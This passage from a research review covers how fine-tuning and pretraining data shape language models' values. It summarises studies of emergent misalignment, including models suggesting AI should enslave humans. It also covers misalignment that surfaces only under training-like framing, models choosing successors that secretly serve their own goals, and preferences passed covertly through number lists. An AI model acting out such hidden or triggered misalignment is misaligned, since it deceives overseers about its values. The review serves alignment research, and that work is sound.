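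They also divided the changes in each model's parameters into a part common to all six beliefs, a part for valence, and a remainder specific to one belief. When they kept only the first two parts in Llama-3.1-8B, the shift fell from 23.1 to 8.9 points. This again suggests that general tone produces a substantial share of the effect, but the particular belief produces more.

### Not saying what it knows

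A model could choose the "incapable" reply in a questionnaire and otherwise behave as before. Wu and colleagues therefore gave the models unrelated tasks and decided in advance which pair of opposite beliefs should affect each task most.

One task was a multiple-choice quiz with "I don't know" added to the possible answers. Models trained on "incapable" reactions gave this answer 6.8 to 15.8 points more often than models trained on "capable" ones. The two versions had about the same knowledge, since their accuracy without the extra option differed by at most 2.2 points. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, the "incapable" version of Qwen3-8B gave "I don't know" a probability of 20.3%, compared with 3.6% for the "capable" version. Across the models, this probability was 2.7 to 5.6 times as high in the "incapable" version. The phrase appeared in only 4 of the 343 "incapable"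 training replies. It appeared in 5 of the "worthless" replies, but training on those had a smaller effect.

In another task, the model was in a situation where it needed something, such as rest or fair treatment, and could either say so or give way. Models trained on "worthless" reactions were 6.9 to 15.3 points less likely to state the need than those trained on "worthy" ones.

These were the only two of the 17 measures on which a prediction clearly held in every set of models. Being "incapable" also made models more likely to stop after hearing that an answer was wrong, but in some models being "worthless" had nearly as large an effect. Other measures, such as stated confidence and giving up on hard problems, mostly varied with valence. Models with positive beliefs accepted unfair divisions of goods more often than models with negative ones, which contradicted the theory. As in the questionnaire,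 the researchers compared the probabilities of prepared answers, so these measures don't cover behaviour over a long conversation.

Telling a model in its prompt that it held a belief also reproduced most of these effects, in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. The change in behaviour therefore seems to follow from the belief, however the model gets it. Reactions in the training data can give a model the belief without anyone stating it.

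### A belief or a way of talking?

One check casts doubt on how closely the learned belief is tied to situations. The researchers scored the same replies after the prompt "Say something." and subtracted these scores from the test scores. After this subtraction, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 22 points to 6.1, and the trained belief no longer stood out from others of the same valence.

In the cake example, training raised the score of "I never explain things properly" by 1.0. If the same reply also gained 0.8 after "Say something.", only 0.2 of the increase would be due to the cake. Most of what Llama learned was similarly general, in that training made it more likely to describe itself as incapable whatever had happened.

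This is a limited problem for a belief about the self, because people who think they are incapable do tend to mention it in many situations, and the belief still changed how the models answered quiz questions. It would be a much bigger problem for an attitude to dogs, because a model that calls everything terrifying, including dogs, has learned to express fear in general rather than a specific attitude to dogs.

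The experiment can't show whether the models formed such attitudes, because every reply in the test expresses a belief about the speaker, and nobody asked the trained models what they themselves thought of late buses. The training data were also artificial, since one language model wrote all the replies and each set expressed a single belief. When the researchers removed the counsellor prompt or replaced it with a standard assistant prompt, the shift shrank to 44–88% of its original size.

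### Warmth and errors of fact

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that emotional training data can also affect a model's judgments about the outside world. They told GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer, for instance by adding empathy and validation, without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

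The warm models made more errors in all four tests of knowledge. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the average increase was 7.43 points. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.)

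The increase depended on what users said about their feelings. When users said they were sad, the gap between the warm and the original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In one of the paper's examples, a user who feels down thinks that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and agrees.

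Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Depending on the model and the question, the error rates of these models ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't explain the warm models' loss of accuracy, although the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't simply become less capable.

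One explanation the researchers suggest is that people often soften the truth to be kind, so kindness and inaccuracy go together in human conversation. A model that learns to sound kinder may therefore also become less accurate. If so, learning a way of expressing feelings changed the models' factual judgments through a link already in the pretraining text. But sympathy for a sad user isn't an attitude toward the Earth, and these models didn't learn to like or dislike anything in particular.

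### The missing experiment

A more direct test would be to train a model on people's feelings about something it has never encountered, then ask it whether that thing is good. A literature search found no experiment of this kind. The closest is the spreadsheet experiment in *Story Imprinting*, which reports similar results with Latin and botany and with GPT-4.1. But models already know a great deal about spreadsheets, and the experiment measured which task the model would choose, not whether it considered spreadsheets good.

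An experiment could instead use two invented fruits, called splinks and phrouths. The names themselves aren't neutral. Waal and Cassani's study used people's ratings of how pleasant invented words are, and *"splink" is happy and "phrouth" is scary* (2022) examines how strongly such words suggest particular emotions, including joy and fear. The researchers would therefore train two copies of a model, one on text by people who love splinks and hate phrouths, and the other on the same text with the names exchanged. They could then compare how much more probable "good" is than "bad" after "Splinks are" and "Phrouths are". With made-up scores, the result might look like this:

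| Training text | Splinks | Phrouths | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People love splinks and hate phrouths | 1.4 | −0.6 | 2.0 |
| People hate splinks and love phrouths | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The effect of the reported feelings is half the gap between the two differences, (2.0 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.8. The effect of the names is the average of the differences, (2.0 + 0.4) / 2 = 1.2. Researchers who trained only the first copy would have attributed all 2.0 to the feelings. Comparing two fruits within one model also cancels any general tendency to judge things bad or good, which was the problem with Llama's belief in its own incompetence.

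To find out which sentences matter, the researchers would need several versions of the training text:

- The model's own reaction: "I hated the splink."
- Someone else's reaction: "Sam hated the splink."
- The feeling as a property: "The splink was disgusting."
- An explicit verdict: "Splinks are bad."
- A neutral report: "I ate the splink at noon."

If the first two versions changed the model's judgment of splinks nearly as much as the fourth, emotional reports would be enough to teach a value judgment. If the model only became better at predicting that Sam would refuse a splink, it would have learned about Sam without learning to judge splinks. The researchers could also check whether the model leaves splinks out when planning a menu, and repeat the moral test suggested earlier for dogs. The same language model should write all the versions, because a model trained on another model's output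 can pick up that model's preferences even when the output never mentions them, an effect called *subliminal learning*.

Experiments could also vary who has the feeling. In *Story Imprinting*, the Assistant showed the helpful characters' odd habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' odd habit in about 10%. Opinions can spread similarly. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on stories in which characters argued about whether to prioritise future generations or people alive today. When the characters who favoured future generations owned things like a Yale sweatshirt, and their opponents had links to less prestigious universities, the model sided with future generations in 54.8% of its answers. When the universities were assigned at random, it did so in 27.5%. A helpful, well-educated splink-hater might therefore influence the Assistant more than a rude one.

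In *Story Imprinting*, a base model picked up the characters' habits much less when the stories were mixed with text resembling pretraining data. The splink reports would therefore need to be a small part of a larger collection of text before we could infer much about pretraining from the result.

If everyone who has tried a splink hated it, splinks probably do taste bad, so even a clear change in the model's verdict could be reasonable. To test whether the model is weighing evidence or has only linked the word "splink" to unhappiness, some of the reports should give a reason unrelated to the fruit, such as a lost job. A model that weighs evidence should ignore those reports when it judges splinks, while one that has only learned the association would still rate the fruit lower.

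## Training on the same content in different words

The splink experiment would keep the fruit the same and change only how people write about it. Researchers have run similar experiments on familiar topics, fine-tuning models on texts that share a subject but differ in wording, format or the request that prompted them.

### Ten features of wording

Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, tested ten features of writing about animal welfare. They built 1,000 pairs of short passages on 100 topics, such as slaughter inspections, laboratory animals and pets. The two passages in a pair are meant to differ in only one feature. One of the pairs for emotion words begins like this:

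- "The crew member found the trembling, frightened animal wedged deep in the ventilation shaft"
- "The crew member found the motionless animal wedged deep in the ventilation shaft"

The first passage goes on to mention the animal's "soft cries", and the second its "vocalizations".

For each feature, Brazilek and Dunn fine-tuned one copy of a model on the 100 passages with the feature and another copy on the 100 without it. They used two small base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, and ran each fine-tune with five random seeds, for 200 in total.

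They then gave each model 50 questions, each with two prepared answers. One question is whether consumers should switch to cage-free eggs. Both answers accept that caged hens suffer, but one concludes that cage-free eggs are the right choice and the other that they cost too much. The score is the average log probability per token of the pro-welfare answer minus that of the other answer, averaged over the questions. A feature's effect is the score after training with it minus the score after training without it.

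| Feature | With / without | Effect in Llama | Effect in Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | "conclusively confirmed" / "preliminary" | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | "moral duty" / "protocol" | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | "frightened" / "motionless" | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative adjectives | "admirable" / within the standard time | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
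| Narrative | A sequence of actions / a list of facts | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | Bleeding / resting | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Immediacy | "right now" / "years ago" | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | "I" / "the crew member" | +0.003 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Sensory detail | Feeling cold steel / accessing a panel | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | "possibly" / "is" | −0.142 | −0.095 |

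These effects are larger than they look because they apply to every token. If both answers have 20 tokens, an effect of 0.171 multiplies the odds of the pro-welfare answer by e^(20 × 0.171), or about 31.

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model picks up a position when the text asserts one, but learns only about the scene when the text just describes it. They advise people who write about animal welfare to avoid hedging and neutral description.

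The study provides less evidence about emotional reports than its list of features suggests. In the example, the frightened animal is the experiencer, not the stimulus. Nobody reports a feeling *about* the animal, as they would in "I was terrified of the dog". The first-person example ("I opened the vent panel") reports an action, so the lack of an effect doesn't show that "I was terrified" and "Sam was terrified" would teach a model the same thing. The lack of an effect does fit the framing test by Wu and colleagues, in which grammatical person wasn't decisive either.

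Some pairs also differ in more than wording. For example, a bleeding animal is in a different situation from a resting one, and a "moral duty" to free trapped animals is a different reason from the risk of contamination.

### Stance and vocabulary

Brazilek and Dunn first tried two other measures and abandoned both. One was MAGIC, which works backwards through training to estimate how much each document influenced the model. As they increased the number of pairs from 100 to 1,000, the estimated effects shrank towards zero, and the largest ones changed sign between versions of the data. Two passages that differ in a few words change the model's parameters in almost the same way, and the small difference between their effects depends mostly on the order in which the model saw the passages.

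The other measure was *perplexity*, which is how badly a model predicts a text, in this case questions about animal welfare. Moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to affect it strongly. But the passages with moral vocabulary used words such as "cruelty" where the passages paired with them had "contamination risk", so they gave the model more practice with the words in the questions. When the researchers wrote new pairs with nearly the same welfare words on both sides, the effects almost disappeared. The models had learned which words to expect, and an essay defending factory farming could have taught them the same thing.

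The final test avoids this problem because the two answers to each question share nearly all their words about animal welfare. But they still differ in structure. The researchers acknowledge that the pro-welfare answers tend to be plain assertions, while the others more often concede a point and then counter it. Hedged passages can also be structured this way. In one, an animal may be trapped, "though" the sensor readings could have another cause. Training on such sentences might make any answer containing "but" more probable, regardless of how the model evaluates the treatment of hens.

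The results for certainty and hedging are also somewhat inconsistent. The two features are almost opposites, so their effects should be about equal in size. They roughly are in Llama, but in Mistral hedging had seven times the effect of certainty. All five runs used the same passages and questions, so a significant result means that another run with them would probably give a similar result, but not that other passages would have the same effect.

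### A preference the models already had

Before any fine-tuning, both models preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions, with scores of 0.774 for Llama and 0.594 for Mistral. Most of the fine-tunes lowered Llama's score, to 0.656 after training on passages with emotion words and to 0.485 after training on those without. The emotion words therefore preserved more of Llama's existing preference but didn't add to it. Llama's score rose above its starting point only after training on passages with moral vocabulary, evaluative adjectives, severe harm or no hedging. Most of the Mistral fine-tunes scored the same as the original model or slightly higher.

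This initial preference is hard to interpret. A larger base model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored only 10.2% in a related study that used open questions about animals. Much of that low score is probably because base models are bad at answering questions in general. Still, a model can prefer the kinder of two prepared answers without bringing up the animals' interests itself.

The experiment is small, with each fine-tune using about 14,000 characters of text, or a few pages. Brazilek works at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, an organization that wants AI systems to care more about animals, and the paper ends with advice for advocates. An independent replication would therefore be valuable, although the researchers have released their data and reported the measures that failed and the scores that fell.

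### Documents without moral commands

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), from the same organization, seems at first to contradict the advice to assert a position. The study used *midtraining*, an extra phase of training on selected documents between pretraining and post-training. A Gemini model wrote about 3,000 memos, research abstracts, news articles and similar documents in which competent institutions take animal welfare into account because it leads to better results. None of the documents tells the reader to care about animals.

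They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the documents and another on pairs of questions and compassionate answers. On 26 open-ended questions about situations that involve animals, the copy trained on documents scored 76.8% and the other scored 40.4%. But the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the comparison can't show that documents work better than answers. The gap also shrank with ordinary instruction training, to 47.9% against 41.7% after 2,500 examples and 52.2% against 51.7% after 5,000.

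The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The documents contain no moral commands, but they make many confident assertions. A sample memo gives precise statistics about foxes and pollinators in Singapore, cites well-known institutions and calls welfare considerations "fundamental to optimal outcomes". By the standards of the ten-feature study, this writing is certain, evaluative and unhedged. Several sample documents also make claims about AI, for instance that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human entities, which is close to telling the model what the Assistant values. Training on documents that made this link to AI produced a more compassionate model than training on documents that didn't.

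The two studies differ on moral vocabulary, which was among the most effective features in the first and mostly absent from the documents in the second. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh didn't compare their documents with versions that used moral terms, which might have worked even better.

The researchers gave the same template to three models and trained Llama on 1,000 documents from each. The result was 46.7% with documents by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 38.4% with documents by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% with documents by Grok-4-Fast. The phrasing may well have made the difference, but each figure comes from a single training run. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also graded the answers and may have favoured those that resembled its own writing.

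### The same code for a different reason

The clearest case of the same content having different effects comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning can make a model broadly harmful. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions. In the version they published in *Nature*, summarized in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the trained model gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers suggested that AI should enslave humans.

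Betley's team also trained models on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. These models didn't become broadly misaligned. The researchers think this is because the request explains why the assistant wrote insecure code, so nothing suggests that it means harm.

However, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that the legitimate request can hide misalignment. GPT-4.1 models trained this way gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When the researchers presented the questions as material for a class, as in the training data, the rate rose to 7.1%. In GPT-4o it was only 0.3%.

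Harmless statements of taste can have a similar effect. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on answers in which the assistant states an unusual preference in art, music or literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models then gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, which didn't happen after training on popular tastes. The models seem to have generalized from the tastes to the kind of speaker who would have them, and adopted that character. This is a reason for caution about the splink experiment, because training a model to say it hates splinks may affect the character it adopts more than its judgment of the fruit.

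### Villains in web pages and in answers

Researchers had produced emergent misalignment almost entirely with text written by language models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested whether text written by humans could also produce it.

The researchers first fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and compared them with copies trained on good advice. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks hidden states down into many simpler features, to find which features the harmful advice had made more active. One of these features is normally active when users try to make a chatbot act as an evil character. When the researchers steered an aligned Gemma 3 model along this feature, 62% of its answers were misaligned.

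They then searched a million web pages for the ones that activated such features most. The top results included fan pages about villains, first-person accounts of abuse and sarcastic political blogs. The models' pretraining data isn't public, so these pages only show the kind of text that might have produced the features.

The team had a model write a question for each page, so that the page could serve as the assistant's reply in training. GPT-4o-mini removed web clutter from the pages but kept their content and tone. For a second version, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new question and answer, using the page only as inspiration. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 with 1,000 examples. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model.

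| Reply | Learning rate | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written page | Low | 2.50% | 20.00% |
| Human-written page | High | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Model-written answer | Low | 2.08% | 4.58% |
| Model-written answer | High | 10.42% | 9.58% |

The model-written answers also worked across models. Gemma 2 reached 10.83% after training on examples based on pages that the researchers selected with Gemma 3's feature. The topic also mattered. When GPT-4o-mini wrote examples from randomly chosen pages instead, Gemma 3's rate was only 3.96% at the high learning rate.

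Vetter and colleagues conclude that the human-written pages didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, and that either the structure of the replies or the phrasing of a language model is important. But at the low learning rate there was no such difference between the pages and the replies, and at the high one the pages damaged the model's ability to answer questions. Incoherent answers can't count as misaligned in this test, so any bad intentions in them would have been missed. Human-written *answers* on the same topics would be a fairer comparison and would also help separate the effect of structure from that of phrasing.

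One interpretation the team offers is that pretraining creates the villain and fine-tuning only connects him to the Assistant. A short, direct answer makes that connection more easily than a fan page, which is recognizably about somebody else. If attitudes work the same way, a few hundred blog posts by people who fear dogs might have little effect on a finished assistant, even though similar posts helped form its idea of a frightening dog during pretraining.

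### An instruction before the examples

If a request can change what a model learns from a reply, developers can choose the request to influence what the model learns. Two groups published this idea in October 2025 under the same name, *inoculation prompting*. Tan and colleagues used maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on them learns both habits. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out during testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

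The training penalty described at the start suggests why. Suppose a model gives the first Spanish word of a reply a probability of 0.01. The penalty is 4.6, and training changes the model a lot to reduce it. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.8, the penalty is only 0.2, so training changes the model much less. The capitals still have a low probability, so the model learns those.

The instruction has to describe the habit. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" largely prevented emergent misalignment from insecure code, but a placebo that only mentioned writing code for users did not. The description can be indirect: after the team had taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked as well as an instruction to speak Spanish. An equivalent test with Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation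 Prompting* that the instructions that most strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training worked best, which fits the same explanation.

Inoculation seems to change when a model shows a habit more than it removes the habit. Dubiński's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. When a question used the same formatting as those 90, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" brought the rate close to zero in most runs. But the rate was nearly 100% when the instruction was included with the question, and still substantial with the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters.

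A later method marks the unwanted examples with an invented word, in the hope that nothing in ordinary conversation will resemble it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that this marker also does not fully confine the unwanted behaviour. Every prompt that contained the word raised the rate of misaligned behaviour, and prompts that negated it or replaced it with ordinary English synonyms often did too.

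Emotional reports sometimes come with an introduction of this kind. If someone writes "I've been scared of dogs since I was six", the terror in the next sentence is easy to predict, so that sentence should change the model's general view of dogs less. "The dog was terrifying" on its own has no such introduction, so models might learn more about dogs from sentences that don't mention who had the feeling. This is only a prediction, because the inoculation experiments used instructions to an assistant rather than ordinary context like that in a blog post.

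## Whether choosing data by content controls the values learned

A developer can choose which online texts about people's fears to train a model on. Suppose it wants an assistant that doesn't dislike dogs. It could delete text about dogs, delete only the sentences that call dogs bad, or add text in which people and assistants treat dogs fairly. Researchers have tried deleting topics and adding text on a large scale. They have hardly tested deleting only explicit judgments, which would leave sentences like "I was terrified of the dog" in the training data.

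### Removing a topic

Deleting a topic from the training data works best for keeping knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract suspect terms from 24,453 scientific documents, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. They tested two filters. The stricter one deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The milder one used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those classified as harmless.

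The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on biology questions when they couldn't compare the possible answers. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text meant to restore the knowledge, whereas safeguards added in post-training usually fail within several hundred steps. The filtered models could still use the information when a prompt supplied it.

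Filtering pretraining data seems to work less well on habits and attitudes. O'Brien's team discusses two other groups who removed toxic text from pretraining data. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful replies than models trained on the toxic text. Those groups suggest that a model has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien's team thinks this applies only to propensities, such as toxicity, which don't require precise knowledge. Scientific facts, by contrast, are precise and come from a small share of the documents.

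Filtering training data is more likely to keep a model from learning a fact about a virus than from learning to dislike dogs. A model that has never read the fact is unlikely to work it out, and documents about the virus are easy to find because they share a technical vocabulary. Learning to dislike dogs takes only a small shift along a scale from good to bad that the model already has. Almost any unhappy story with a dog in it could contribute to that shift, and these stories are harder to find because they may be mainly about postmen, divorces or holidays.

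An attitude may also be much easier to restore than knowledge. In the experiment on first-person reactions, a few hundred short replies were enough to change a model's beliefs about itself. That test measured something very different from a biology exam, so the amounts of data aren't strictly comparable, but a few hundred short replies contain far less text than 300 million tokens.

### Removing explicit judgments

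No study seems to have deleted only the explicit value statements from a large body of text and then measured which attitudes a model still learned. The first-person reactions come closest to such a test, because the researchers had in effect already filtered out those statements.

Suppose an editor wants to stop a model from learning that it is incapable, and searches the 343 replies written from that belief for words that name it. According to Wu and colleagues, such words occurred in at most 1.2% of the replies for any belief. That is

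0.012 × 343 ≈ 4 replies.

The editor deletes those four replies and leaves the other 339, almost 99% of the data. The remaining replies include equivalents of "I must have read the timetable wrong again", which reveal the belief without naming it. Nobody has retrained the models without the four replies, but they are unlikely to account for much of the effect.

A better filter would flag replies that let a reader infer the belief. Even that might not be enough, because the belief still spread, though more weakly, when Wu's team trained a model on only the less revealing half of the data.

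The stricter such a filter is, the closer it comes to removing a whole topic. To remove every hint that dogs are frightening, an editor would have to delete "I crossed the road when I saw the dog" as well as "Dogs are dangerous". An assistant trained on the remaining text might judge dogs fairly but be unable to explain why a dinner guest who fears dogs would want one shut in the kitchen.

### Adding text that shows the wanted values

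In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared removing text about AI from the training data with adding more of it. They suspected that a model trained on many stories about treacherous AI learns to predict that an AI assistant will be treacherous, and so acts treacherously when it plays that role.

The researchers pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one version on ordinary web text and another on text from which a blocklist had removed most material about AI, 9.30% of the pretraining data. They trained the remaining two on ordinary text plus about 1% documents written by language models, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves well in one version's documents and badly in the other's. The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, such as building a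 successor that follows its developers' goals or one that secretly serves the model's own. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

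Removing the topic from the training data helped, but adding good examples helped far more, even on scenarios that none of the documents covered. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text may have had almost no preference. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model was trained on almost no text about AI in such situations. The good examples often describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it.

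Much of the benefit remained after post-training. The model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Both had the same fine-tuning and preference training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. Adding the examples only in the last 1% of base-model training produced a final model 2 percentage points worse than adding them throughout. Models trained with the good examples scored 2 to 4 points lower on average in tests of general ability.

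After post-training, the model trained on the documents about badly behaved AI unexpectedly chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. This fits the suggestion that a model can learn what to avoid from bad examples, and it is another reason to doubt that deleting text with unwanted attitudes is always wise.

These results show that added text can change how a model expects an assistant to act. But the added documents state explicitly what an AI does and why, in situations like those in the test, so the results don't show whether a model would learn as much from people's reported feelings. Each version also comes from a single training run, and the researchers measured only choices between two written options.

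### How little it takes to undo

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how well the effects of such added text persist through later training. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can either follow a charter that shares out the work fairly or pick the cheapest crew.

Researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow a charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew that the charter called for was also the cheapest. When the charter later called for a crew that was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

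In another run, the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk breaks the charter by picking the cheapest crew. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking clerks picked the cheapest crew 46% of the time when 2% of its examples favoured the charter, down from 92%.

The result is less surprising given that only the 164 examples showed which motive should take priority. The other 8,028 fit both motives equally well. But developers can rarely check every example in a large fine-tuning set against the values they want, and they can easily miss a few hundred that conflict with those values.

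Asking the model about its values wouldn't have revealed the change. In conversation, it explained and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

The documents also only partly taught the models to follow rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the examples. GLM followed those clauses 53% of the time after training on documents about them, compared with 19% for a version trained on unrelated text. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the documents described the clauses without showing a clerk applying them.

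Evidence from AI companies is also mixed. Baines's team cites an OpenAI study in which the effects of such documents tended to disappear when the model learned to reason, and an Anthropic study in which some of the effects persisted through reinforcement learning.

### A preference hidden in numbers

All these methods rely on an editor being able to see which texts carry a value. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, which showed that this isn't always possible. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the set-up. The researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a student model on these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes picks cats.

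Cloud's team filtered out any explicit reference to the animal, and the student still acquired the preference. They explained this by the fact that teacher and student started as the same model. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let d be the difference between the teacher's parameters and the original model's. For a small d, the teacher's outputs on number lists differ from the original's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to changes in the parameters. The student starts at the original parameters, and training it to match the teacher's outputs moves it by roughly

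s = ηJᵀJd,

where η is a small positive number. The product of this step with the teacher's own change is

s · d = η|Jd|²,

which can't be negative. Learning to imitate the teacher on numbers therefore moves the student's parameters in the teacher's general direction, and the love of cats can come along. A model that started elsewhere has a different J, so the argument gives no reason to expect the same result.

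In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether the teacher and student need to share a starting point. They used small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how often a student favoured the animal more than every control did, and how much its probability of naming the animal typically rose in those cases.

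| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in those cases, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting parameters and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

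The effect is much larger when the models share a starting point, but some of it remains when they don't. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all of a model's parameters with the simplest standard method. This counts against the idea that the effect comes only from LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small add-on to the model.

To find out what carries the preference, the researchers generated new lists by drawing numbers at random, with each number appearing about as often as in the teacher's lists. These lists kept 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5 to 36% in OLMo. Part of the preference for an animal can therefore come from a slight excess of certain numbers across the lists, which a content filter can't detect in any individual list.

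The ability to pass on a preference and the ability to pick one up also developed at different times in pretraining. For example, a Pythia model saved at step 85,000 of 143,000 was better at passing on preferences than at picking them up. A test in which a model teaches an identical copy of itself could therefore miss a preference that a different model would learn from the same teacher.

Subliminal learning matters for text that models write, including the documents Tice's and Baines's teams used to teach good behaviour. A document about an honest AI could pass on some unrelated preference of the model that wrote it. Subliminal learning doesn't explain how a model might absorb fear from human dog-walkers, because they share no parameters with it.

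One of Tang's experiments is more encouraging for filters. The researchers fine-tuned teacher models to prefer bears, using documents that presented bears as people's favourite animal. They then trained student models on a teacher's next-word probabilities for text screened to exclude animal words. As the researchers removed the statements of preference from more of the teacher's documents, the students picked up less of the preference, and almost none once all the statements were gone. Deleting explicit judgments can therefore work, at least when the rest of the documents contain little that favours bears. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but reduced how much of it the students learned.

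### Love, freedom and the choice of base model

When developers curate the data for one stage of training, the model still learns values from the other stages. A *reward model* scores possible replies, and developers use its scores to train an assistant. They usually build one by training an existing language model on pairs of replies in which people have marked the one they prefer. The scores should then reflect those people's preferences.

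Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models also reflect the language model they are built on. They gave reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for every token in the vocabulary. A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. Across 54 such prompts and ten leading reward models, those built on Llama tended to rank words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma tended to rank words about relationships higher.

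The difference was already present in the language models' own probabilities. To compare two models, one could take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they give to each word, but this exaggerates words that neither would ever use. Christian's team therefore weighted the logarithm by the word's average probability. If p is a word's probability in Gemma and q its probability in Llama, then

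score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p).

Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.05 and Llama gives it 0.5. The score is the mean probability (0.275) times the natural log of the ratio (2.3), or about 0.63. A nonsense token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a larger ratio but a score of only about 0.000003. On this measure, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma assistants compared. The earlier versions, which had only been pretrained, also differed in how they ranked words for achievement and relationships.

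When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical preference data, the difference between those built on Llama and Gemma shrank as the data grew, but it took about 100,000 pairs of replies to mostly remove it. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after that much training. The evidence suggests that the differences come from pretraining, but it can't trace them to any particular text, because the companies' models differ in more than their data. One-word answers are also weak evidence of how an assistant would weigh freedom against love in a real decision.

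### Values that shift during post-training

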